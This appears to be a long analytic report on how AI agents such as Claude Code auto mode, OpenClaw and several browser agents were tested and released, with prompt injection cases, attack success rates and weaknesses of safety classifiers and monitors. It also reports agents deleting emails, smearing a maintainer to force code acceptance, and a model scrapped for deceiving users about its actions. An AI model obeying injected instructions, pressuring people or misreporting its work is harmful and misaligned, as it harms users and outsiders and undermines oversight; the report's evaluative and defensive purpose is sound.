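Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. Auto mode became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. The product has kept changing since, and some changes restored a human check. For example, in an interactive auto mode session, Claude Code now asks the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project's folders.

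Others gave the agent more freedom. In October, Anthropic introduced "mods", add-ons that can change how Claude Code itself behaves. Since 9 November, mods that Claude writes have turned on in auto mode without the user's approval. Neither firm's published tests could have covered this, because the tests predate mods.

On 29 September, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for some scripted runs, which have no user present, if they used a cloud provider or had usage reporting turned off. By late November, it had returned these runs to Manual mode, in which Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance. Anthropic gave no reason for the reversal in its release notes or documentation.

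The October extension to other Claude apps went further beyond the evidence. Anthropic says in its notice that it used findings from internal and outside testing to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the published data cover only Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work, and many don't program. They might be worse than the testers at judging a shell command but better at noticing that an email is about to go to the wrong person. No published figure shows how often these users or auto mode would catch such a mistake.

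In Cowork, the setting is called "Automatically approve". According to Anthropic's help page for administrators, new tasks start in this mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans it isn't the default, but members can choose it unless an administrator removes it.

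## OpenClaw: an independent personal agent and its path to OpenAI

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can clear a person's inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a hobby in November 2025, and it became very popular about two months later. No company developed it, so it had no staff trial, safety team or staged release. Researchers, employers and governments mostly examined it after people had connected it to their email and files. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, which released its own always-on agents in September.

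### How it works

OpenClaw is a harness that people install on their own computers. It uses an outside model, such as Claude or GPT, and receives instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Suppose someone on a train sends it "check me in for tomorrow's flight". OpenClaw, running on their computer at home, passes this to the model along with notes from earlier conversations. The model generates a request to search the person's email for the booking, then another to open the airline's website. OpenClaw carries out each request, returns the result to the model, and eventually sends the boarding pass to the chat.

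By default, the agent can do whatever the user's account can do on that computer. It can also read the stored keys to the user's other accounts, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A sandbox would limit this, but the user has to turn it on. The files and emails the agent reads may also go to the company that runs the model, perhaps without the user realising.

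The agent's long-term memory makes prompt injection harder to contain. IMDA describes how an attacker could plant several instructions at different times. Each would be reasonable by itself, but the agent could later combine them and leak data. Restarting the program doesn't remove the instructions.

Security experts worry about OpenClaw because it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out, a combination one researcher called the "lethal trifecta" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Any agent that answers email has all three, so a developer can't remove the danger without removing much of what people want from the agent.

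### How it spread

Willison (2026) found from the project's code that it was called Clawdbot from 4 January, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. The first name was too close to Anthropic's Claude. Criminals exploited the confusion by impersonating the project as Moltbot, according to *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber-incident team.

Willison noted that by 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared, OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub. Stars indicate interest rather than the number of users. In April the project claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). In July, OpenClaw announced that 4.5 million "new claws" were being created every week, but it did not explain whether a claw is a person, an installation or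 a single agent.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. This count would miss installations on well-protected home networks, so the total was probably higher and the vulnerable share lower.

Many of the newcomers weren't programmers, and some of them contributed changes to the software. Vincent Koc, now the project's chief architect, told GitHub that a good proportion of accepted first-time contributions came from non-developers. They had an agent write the change, and the maintainers helped them finish it. The maintainers' review matters more in these cases because the contributor may not be able to judge the code.

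### Incidents

Mijares Torres reported that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after a user gave it access to iMessage. ThaiCERT reported that an agent deleted emails from the inbox of a Meta employee who works on AI. If someone in that job can lose control of an agent, lack of technical knowledge can't be the whole problem.

On 12 February, Willison discussed an incident that affected someone who had not chosen to use an agent. An agent publicly attacked the reputation of an open-source project's volunteer maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code. Willison asked anyone running "something like OpenClaw" not to let it do this. Only the agent's owner could have acted on that advice. The maintainer, like the passenger in Shi and DiFranzo's example, never saw a permission prompt.

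These cases show what can happen but not how often, because people report dramatic failures and rarely post about an uneventful week. There is also little sign that ordinary users thought much about the danger. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email…* (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found only 162 that dealt with security, or fewer than one in 150.

### Employers and public authorities

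Employers were among the first to restrict OpenClaw. In January Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts because it was "unvetted and high-risk". An executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs if they ran it on their regular work laptops, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Both acted because nobody had shown the software was safe, which took much less work than proving it was dangerous.

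China's industry ministry followed with a warning on 5 February after finding people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* reported that the ministry told organisations to check what they had exposed to the internet and to control who could log in, but didn't ban the software.

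PPC Land (2026) reports that on 12 February the Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning about OpenClaw and similar agents. It called them a "Trojan horse" and asked people and companies not to use them on sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). By contrast, the head of the UK's data protection authority described agentic AI as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

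China went further in March, when the central government told state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. On 11 March the ministry's National Vulnerability Database published what Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) described as "six dos and six don'ts". It told users to run the latest official version with as few permissions as possible, and to avoid copies from unofficial sites and skills that ask for passwords. It also warned that connecting messaging apps, the main way people use OpenClaw, could give the agent too much power over files.

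At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that people were adopting OpenClaw even faster.

Singapore's guide came out on 14 May and is the most practical of these documents. IMDA advises people to keep the agent off their main computer, to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, and to require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It says software should enforce those approvals, because a model can ignore or "forget" an instruction to ask first. It also advises users to test this before relying on it. When asked to "clean up the folder", the agent should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval.

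Few hobbyists will do all that. IMDA accepts that a useful assistant needs broad access, but argues that people should take on the risk deliberately rather than through settings they never looked at. OpenClaw's defaults work against this. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made installation faster but still left the sandbox off by default.

The authorities acted fairly quickly. The first warning came ten weeks after the first code and only a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular. But the software was already public, so they could not delay its release. China could keep it off government computers, and the other authorities could give advice.

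### Flaws found in public

IMDA says that OpenClaw had no extensive security testing before release because it began as a hobby project that Steinberger "vibe-coded", meaning he had AI write the code. Once it became popular, outsiders did that testing in public. In a post for OpenClaw, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. The project accepted and published 535 of them, nearly five real flaws a day, and closed 746 as invalid.

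Steinberger uses these figures to argue that openness made the software safer, writing that "open is how we get to safe at all." Anyone can read the code, so researchers found problems early, and companies that had begun to depend on OpenClaw helped fix them. Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent contributed engineers, and OpenAI gave the project a tool that looks for security flaws. The record partly supports him. OpenClaw's flaws are public, while outsiders cannot count those that Anthropic found in Cowork before its release, and Steinberger says that fewer reports are now coming in.

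He also complains that many reports are worthless. Of 109 reports marked critical, the project published 14 and rejected 95, or 87%. He mocks one type that is roughly "the agent runs commands, therefore it is vulnerable". He is right to reject those, because the agent is meant to run commands.

Other cases are harder, because the project decides what counts as a flaw. Its security policy assumes that each agent serves one trusted person. If the owner adds the agent to a shared Slack channel, anyone there may be able to give it orders. Steinberger considers this intended behavior, while IMDA lists it as a gap in access control. Whether it counts as a flaw affects the statistics, but either way a colleague could tell the owner's agent to forward a file. Assuming a single trusted user also doesn't protect against prompt injection.

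The paper "Agents of Chaos" led to a similar disagreement. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and found what Steinberger calls "ugly failures". He objects that they disabled the guardrails, gave the agents administrator powers and broad command access, and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The complaint about guardrails is fair, and he says the researchers have since added a short acknowledgment. His objection to the missing sandbox is weaker, since OpenClaw doesn't turn one on by default.

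OpenClaw's test results also depend on which model it runs. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested it on 205 attack cases with GPT-5.4 mini and again with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. With GPT-5.4 mini, none of the 12 attempts to make it run harmful code succeeded. With so few attempts, though, even a true success rate of 22% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. With both models, OpenClaw defended poorly against attempts to gather information about the system, and against attacks made while it was taking in outside content or updating its memory.

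This dependence makes it hard to say who should test the whole agent. A model company tests its model, the project maintains the harness, other people write the skills, and the user picks the permissions, but nobody is responsible for testing the combination a particular person runs. Bai, Duan and colleagues' comparison of harnesses showed that a good result for one part may not carry over to the combination.

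Steinberger also used to answer to nobody for OpenClaw's releases, so he could delay one but nobody could make him. He writes that releases "used to be just me", but that an employee of the project's new foundation now takes part and each release must pass set checks. A vendor can reverse a decision for most of its users at once, as Anthropic did when it returned scripted runs to Manual mode, but OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy and alter the code, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

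### Checks on add-on skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a task. People share skills on ClawHub, a site where almost anyone could publish one. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February and 824 by 16 February, according to IMDA. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Macs. Other skills were carelessly written. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys, TechInformed reported.

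In February OpenClaw began to send every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The check works like this:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into one file and computes a fingerprint of it.
2. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing verdict.
3. Otherwise VirusTotal receives the whole skill, and an AI model based on Google's Gemini reads it and summarises what it does.
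4. ClawHub approves a "benign" skill automatically, adds a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) described the same automatic approval. Anthropic's plugin directory adds a human reviewer by default. ClawHub's approach suits a volunteer project with thousands of submissions, but a dangerous skill can be approved if the automated checks miss it.

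OpenClaw acknowledged this weakness in its announcement, calling the scan "not a silver bullet" and warning that a skill can use ordinary language to get an agent to do something harmful without containing recognisable malware. The daily scan helps when an author later makes a harmless skill malicious. The project published no miss rate, so it is unknown how many malicious skills still get through.

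Steinberger reports that in one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, about 460 of them appeals from developers whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated without the number of skills scanned, but the appeals did create plenty of work for people, whose time the scanner was meant to save.

### Steinberger's move and the foundation

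Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, after a week of talks with the major AI companies in San Francisco. He wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which he wrote would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" and access to the latest models and research. Steinberger, who knew the software best, was in effect saying that OpenClaw wasn't yet ready for ordinary people, although many were already using it.

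Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". He expected such work to become "core to our product offerings", according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

OpenClaw moved to a non-profit foundation, which it introduced in July with ten named staff. The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral between model companies. Steinberger still makes the main decisions, especially technical ones, while leading a team called Claw Labs inside OpenAI. OpenAI is also a major donor and pays for some of the computing. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and other companies could take the code elsewhere if OpenAI's influence grew too strong. Still, someone who reviews OpenClaw's releases while working for a model company has divided loyalties.

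The foundation has given the project more people for security work. OpenClaw's security roadmap separates protections already released from those still in progress or only being researched. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that defenders can catch up with agents in general. In NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, he says that AI companies have engineers working "around the clock" on new features.

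### Always-on agents from larger companies

Other companies soon offered agents that people could leave running or direct from a phone. Some of these agents have a documented connection to OpenClaw, but the only evidence linking the others to it is that they came later.

| Product | What it is | Documented link to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Scout | Always-on agents for businesses | Uses OpenClaw's open-source technology |
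| Nvidia NemoClaw | OpenClaw packaged with Nvidia's models and a protected environment | Installs OpenClaw itself |
| Tools from Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax | Chinese agents | Compatible with OpenClaw |
| OpenAI Dots | Always-on agents for paying ChatGPT users | Steinberger works at OpenAI |
| Claude Code Remote Control | Directs a coding session from a phone or browser | None stated |
| Meta Muse | Free personal agent for consumers | None stated |

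Microsoft is the clearest case of a workaround becoming a product. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and a few months later the company announced Scout. The foundation describes Scout as having "enterprise-grade security and controls", but its announcement includes no test results. AI.com went further in February, advertising an easy and secure version of OpenClaw for people without technical skills, but Willison found that people could only reserve a name.

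Anthropic's Remote Control is a doubtful case. Willison filed his note about it under his "openclaw" tag, but Wu's account of the feature doesn't mention OpenClaw. As for Google, The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* mentioned only that Google DeepMind had shown interest in autonomous workflows.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. A Dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that people will soon be able to control several at once. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. This is safer than OpenClaw's default in one respect, because a mistake there doesn't touch the files on the user's laptop. But a Dot that handles someone's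 email is still exposed to prompt injection.

Given Altman's statement in February, Steinberger's hiring probably had something to do with Dots. The statement doesn't establish that Dots contain OpenClaw code or that Steinberger's team built them. The Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) mentions neither Steinberger nor OpenClaw.

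The day before the launch, OpenAI announced it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. That fault would be especially serious in an always-on agent, because the owner often has only the agent's report to go by. OpenAI executives assured reporters that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a Platformer story.

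OpenAI's researchers therefore had enough influence to stop a model, even though this somewhat hurt the company just before its biggest event of the year. The assurance about Dots also concerned the model, and didn't cover how the agent handles a hostile email, when it asks for approval, or whether anyone outside OpenAI had tried to mislead it. Huamani's report mentions no test of the finished product, and Altman didn't discuss security on stage.

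Only paying customers could use Dots at first, which limited how many people an early fault could affect. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday".

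## Browser agents: three releases with different amounts of testing

A browser agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in its user's web browser, where the accounts a personal agent needs are usually already open. OpenAI, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity each released one in the summer of 2025. Prompt injection was the main security problem for all three, but the companies tested for it differently and published very different amounts about it.

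### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs the same loop as other agents, with a web page as its environment. At each step, the harness records the current page as a screenshot, code, or an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's text and buttons made for screen readers. The model then chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing text.

Anthropic explains the danger with the example of a user who asks the agent to answer the meeting requests in their inbox. The agent has to read the messages, and anyone can send one. A message that looks like a supplier's enquiry could contain hidden instructions for the agent to forward confidential emails to an outsider before it writes the replies.

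Such an attack is much more damaging when the user is logged in to websites. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib write in *Agentic Browser Security* that this protection doesn't help against an agent that acts with the user's full privileges on every site where they are logged in. A stranger's comment on a discussion site could therefore lead to the theft of an email.

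The danger also depends on where the browser runs. ChatGPT agent used a remote browser, so it could reach only the accounts the user had logged into there or connected separately. Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Chrome extension worked in the user's own browser, with its existing logins.

These features came from the vendors rather than from users' workarounds. OpenAI combined Operator, its product for using a browser, with deep research, its product for writing reports. Anthropic called browser use the "next logical step" after connecting Claude to calendars and documents. Each company could therefore test its product before releasing it.

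### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a new model, related to OpenAI o3, that could use the remote browser, a command line and the user's connected accounts.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could do so, but earlier models had come close and this one was slightly better. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with this classification, which required stronger safeguards. The agent probably came under these rules partly because it used a new model, not just a new harness.

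Most of the outside testing that OpenAI described in detail concerned biology. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous answers from a pre-release version. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. Before release, the company either fixed each problem or decided after review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the product for 40 hours and got past some layers of its defences but never all of them. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure.

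SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested the agent before it was finished, and OpenAI seems to have changed it during the testing period. In two of the tests, the agent began to answer after one short step instead of a long series of searches, and it scored below o3. Those two results may understate what the released agent could do.

OpenAI published less evidence on prompt injection. It reported that several cybersecurity organisations had attacked the agent during development, but it didn't name them or publish their results, because it didn't want to give attackers a guide. That is a good reason to withhold details of the attacks, but publishing how many succeeded would hardly have helped an attacker.

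OpenAI's own scores show that ChatGPT agent was better than its predecessor, the o3 version of Operator, at ignoring stray instructions but slightly worse at protecting data. On cases drawn from red-teaming, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, compared with 89% for Operator. It resisted the theft of data already in the conversation 78% of the time, compared with 80% for Operator. When the agent would first have to fetch the data, the figures were 67% and 75%.

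These scores leave out the product's other protections. Automated filters checked for attacks, and OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory to prevent data theft. The agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of the actions that required it. OpenAI believed that flaws in the test made the 91% figure too low. On sensitive sites such as email or bank accounts, "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The card doesn't give the attack success rate with all the protections in place, which would have been the most useful figure for customers.

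Two government institutes also tested the product, at different times and for different dangers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before release. OpenAI gave it material that ordinary attackers lack, including the monitoring model's reasoning. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for many requests. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the card, but had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest.

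OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) gave a fuller timeline. UK AISI's work continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Towards the end, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US Commerce Department's institute was then called, also had early access. OpenAI invited it to test the biological safeguards on prototypes. To prepare for security testing, CAISI used its early access to learn how the agent was built, but it attacked the product only after release. It found two previously unknown flaws. At first CAISI thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the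 attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but customers already had the product. The company dates this work to July, so the flaws were probably open for days or weeks at most before CAISI found them. A test attack on the finished product before release might have found them without exposing customers.

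The success rate and the speed of the repair are OpenAI's own figures. NIST, a US government agency, confirmed in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI had helped the companies find security problems, but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The security company Aurascape also reported a flaw on 4 August, which OpenAI confirmed the same day and patched within two weeks. Aurascape said the flaw affected only a temporary machine and exposed no customer data.

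### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic first gave its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers on the Max plan in August 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) says the company still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release and reports the attack rates that worried it.

Anthropic's testers used 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic didn't state how many cases the set contained.

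All these tests used an experimental "autonomous mode". By default, the extension asked users for permission before high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. Willison acknowledged that the company didn't recommend autonomous mode, but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such a tool without completely reliable protection.

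Even a low success rate is more serious when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten attempts, that chance is about 70% at a success rate of 11.2% and about 13% at a rate of 1.4%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompt injections, not specifically in a browser. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would give 38% and 99%, so it is roughly right for the first few attempts but exaggerates the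 danger from a very persistent attacker.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025, after three months, and to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. This was slower than the Cowork release, which went from Max to Pro in four days. Anthropic supported the November expansion with a new test, in which an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the older Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards. Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. For the December expansion, it cited "months of real-world testing" but gave no new attack success rate.

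A model that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another. In February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 in several settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. That setting is closer to browsing than coding is, though it wasn't the Chrome extension.

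Later in 2026, Anthropic made the extension generally available on every paid plan. A classifier now approves or blocks actions in the browser, using the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. This is on by default, but users can switch it off and approve actions themselves. It succeeds the experimental mode that Anthropic had advised against in 2025. The browser agent was Anthropic's own idea, but its automatic approvals grew out of Claude Code users skipping permission prompts.

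With this release, Anthropic also introduced a harder test, built on attacks from professional red-teamers. It retired the original test because none of its attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. The table combines figures from all three announcements, the last of which is Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Test | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With safeguards |
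|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that the measured success rate depends heavily on which attacks are tested. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it reported an attack success rate of 1.4%. Against the stronger attacks of 2026, the same model with the best safeguards available in November 2025 had a rate of 16.7%, about twelve times as high. Those safeguards cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths in the first test but by only about one-twentieth in the second. The November figure was accurate for the attacks Anthropic knew, but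 it made the extension look much safer than it was against attackers with better methods.

The 0% for Opus 5 could go out of date in the same way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that this test had 129 scenarios and that the result holds only with auto mode's protections on. The calculation used for Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for this test. New kinds of attack could succeed more often. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target" and adds successful new attacks to its training.

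No outsider has published a test that confirms these figures. Trajectory Labs' test left out the extension's safeguards.

The browser version of the classifier can receive the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety guide, whereas the one Anthropic described for Claude Code in March 2026 never received what the agent had read. The screenshot is probably necessary, since a click on a point on the screen means little without it. But an attacker may have written some of what it shows, so the browser classifier is less protected against being misled. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the screenshot, which matters to anyone using the agent with private documents.

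### Comet

Comet is a complete browser with an AI assistant in its sidebar. Staufer and colleagues, who recorded only public information up to the end of 2025, found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no third-party testing.

Perplexity paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit the assistant in April 2025, before launch. Trail of Bits didn't publish its findings until February 2026, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. Its testers got the assistant to send a user's private Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch".

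However, on 25 July 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, told Perplexity about a very similar problem. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, text a stranger had put on it could direct the assistant to the user's email. Chaikin and Sahib showed that an attacker could use this to obtain a one-time password and take over the user's Perplexity account. Brave had a commercial interest in Comet's flaws because it was developing its own browsing agent, but Perplexity acknowledged this flaw.

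Perplexity may have blocked the exact attacks in the audit without removing the weakness behind them. Chaikin and Sahib traced the problem to Comet passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. That separation is also one of the five recommendations Trail of Bits published from its audit. A company can truthfully report that it fixed what its testers found even if the product it releases is still vulnerable to similar attacks.

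Perplexity took longer to repair Comet than OpenAI took to repair ChatGPT agent, which was one day. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. After publication, Brave discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, since the attack on ChatGPT agent depended on two specific software flaws, while Comet's problem lay in how the assistant handled every page.

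Tom's Hardware noted that only paying customers could use Comet at that time. By early October, Perplexity had opened it to the public. The security company ActiveFence wrote in *Perplexing* (2025) that this gave millions of people access. It also showed that hidden text could make the assistant display phishing links. Perplexity later raised its rating of that flaw's severity. On 21 October, Brave published another prompt injection weakness in Comet. Perplexity had therefore opened Comet to everyone while outsiders were still finding the kind of problem that Trail of Bits had identified in April.

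According to PPC Land, Perplexity said it had fixed the August flaw and had a bounty programme that pays people for reporting others. In October the company described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. In November it gave users a visible record of the assistant's actions and more control over steps such as logging in and paying, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. In December it released BrowseSafe, a model that scans web pages for prompt injections.

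Perplexity reported that BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. That would be a miss rate of 9%. But the company's own page for the model, *BrowseSafe*, gives an F1 score of 90.4%, which is a different measure. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct):

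F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that caught only 82.5% of attacks but raised no false alarms would score 90.4%, and so would one that caught every attack but whose warnings were false 17.5% of the time. From the score alone, the miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 17.5%. Like OpenAI's scores for its model, this score also doesn't measure how often an attack on the whole product succeeds.

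A newer benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), improves on this by pairing each attacked page with a harmless version, which makes false alarms easier to count. It also records when a deployed system detected each attack, so testers can see whether a detector trained on older attacks fails on newer ones, which is the problem behind Opus 4.5's two very different scores.

### Who tested, and who was exposed first

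| | ChatGPT agent | Claude in Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | OpenAI; outside groups and two government institutes on biology; unnamed security firms on prompt injection | Anthropic; no outside tester named | Trail of Bits, on prompt injection |
| Published at release | Detailed card, with injection scores for the model alone | Attack rates with and without safeguards | No test results found |
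| First users | Number not in the card | 1,000 Max subscribers | Paying customers |
| Tests after release | CAISI and UK AISI, private researchers | Anthropic, with attacks from outside red-teamers | Brave, ActiveFence and other outside researchers |

ChatGPT agent had the most outside testing before release, but much of it addressed the risk that people would misuse the agent to cause a biological disaster. The danger to ordinary customers was that someone else would misdirect the agent. OpenAI listed "broader user reach" among the risks that were new since Operator's research preview, but released the agent without publishing an attack success rate for the complete product.

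Anthropic named no outside tester for its pilot, and its published rates were poor. But starting with 1,000 people probably protected the public better than OpenAI's longer list of testers did, because an undiscovered flaw could affect only those users. The published rates also let critics such as Willison judge the risk for themselves. However, such a small pilot probably attracted few real attacks, and Anthropic's November article gives no count of them.

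Comet shows that a company may have tested a product even if it published no record of the test. Perplexity chose a capable tester and asked the right question three months before Brave did. But customers couldn't know about the audit, and other researchers had to find the weakness again. If Perplexity had published a short summary at launch, outsiders could have checked sooner whether the repairs worked.

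None of the three companies' accounts mentions an outsider who could have stopped the release. CAISI and UK AISI worked under voluntary agreements, and Perplexity decided what to do with the audit it had bought.

### Atlas, Chrome and Cowork's own browser

OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its agent mode acts inside the user's browser, with what OpenAI calls "the same space, context, and data". The criticism of Comet seems to have influenced Atlas. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations for the release. If so, publishing a flaw in one company's product improved another company's product before launch, which a confidential audit can't do.

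OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after Atlas's release, describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses before criminals do. This attacker tests the agent far more often than a yearly audit would, but OpenAI runs the tests and chooses what to report. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

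Google described its safeguards for an agent in Chrome in December 2025 and released the agent to paying subscribers in the United States the following month. One safeguard is a second model that compares each planned action with the user's request. It doesn't see the web page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly. Claude's browser check does see the page. Gray Swan's late-2025 benchmark found attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it tested the models, not Chrome's safeguards.

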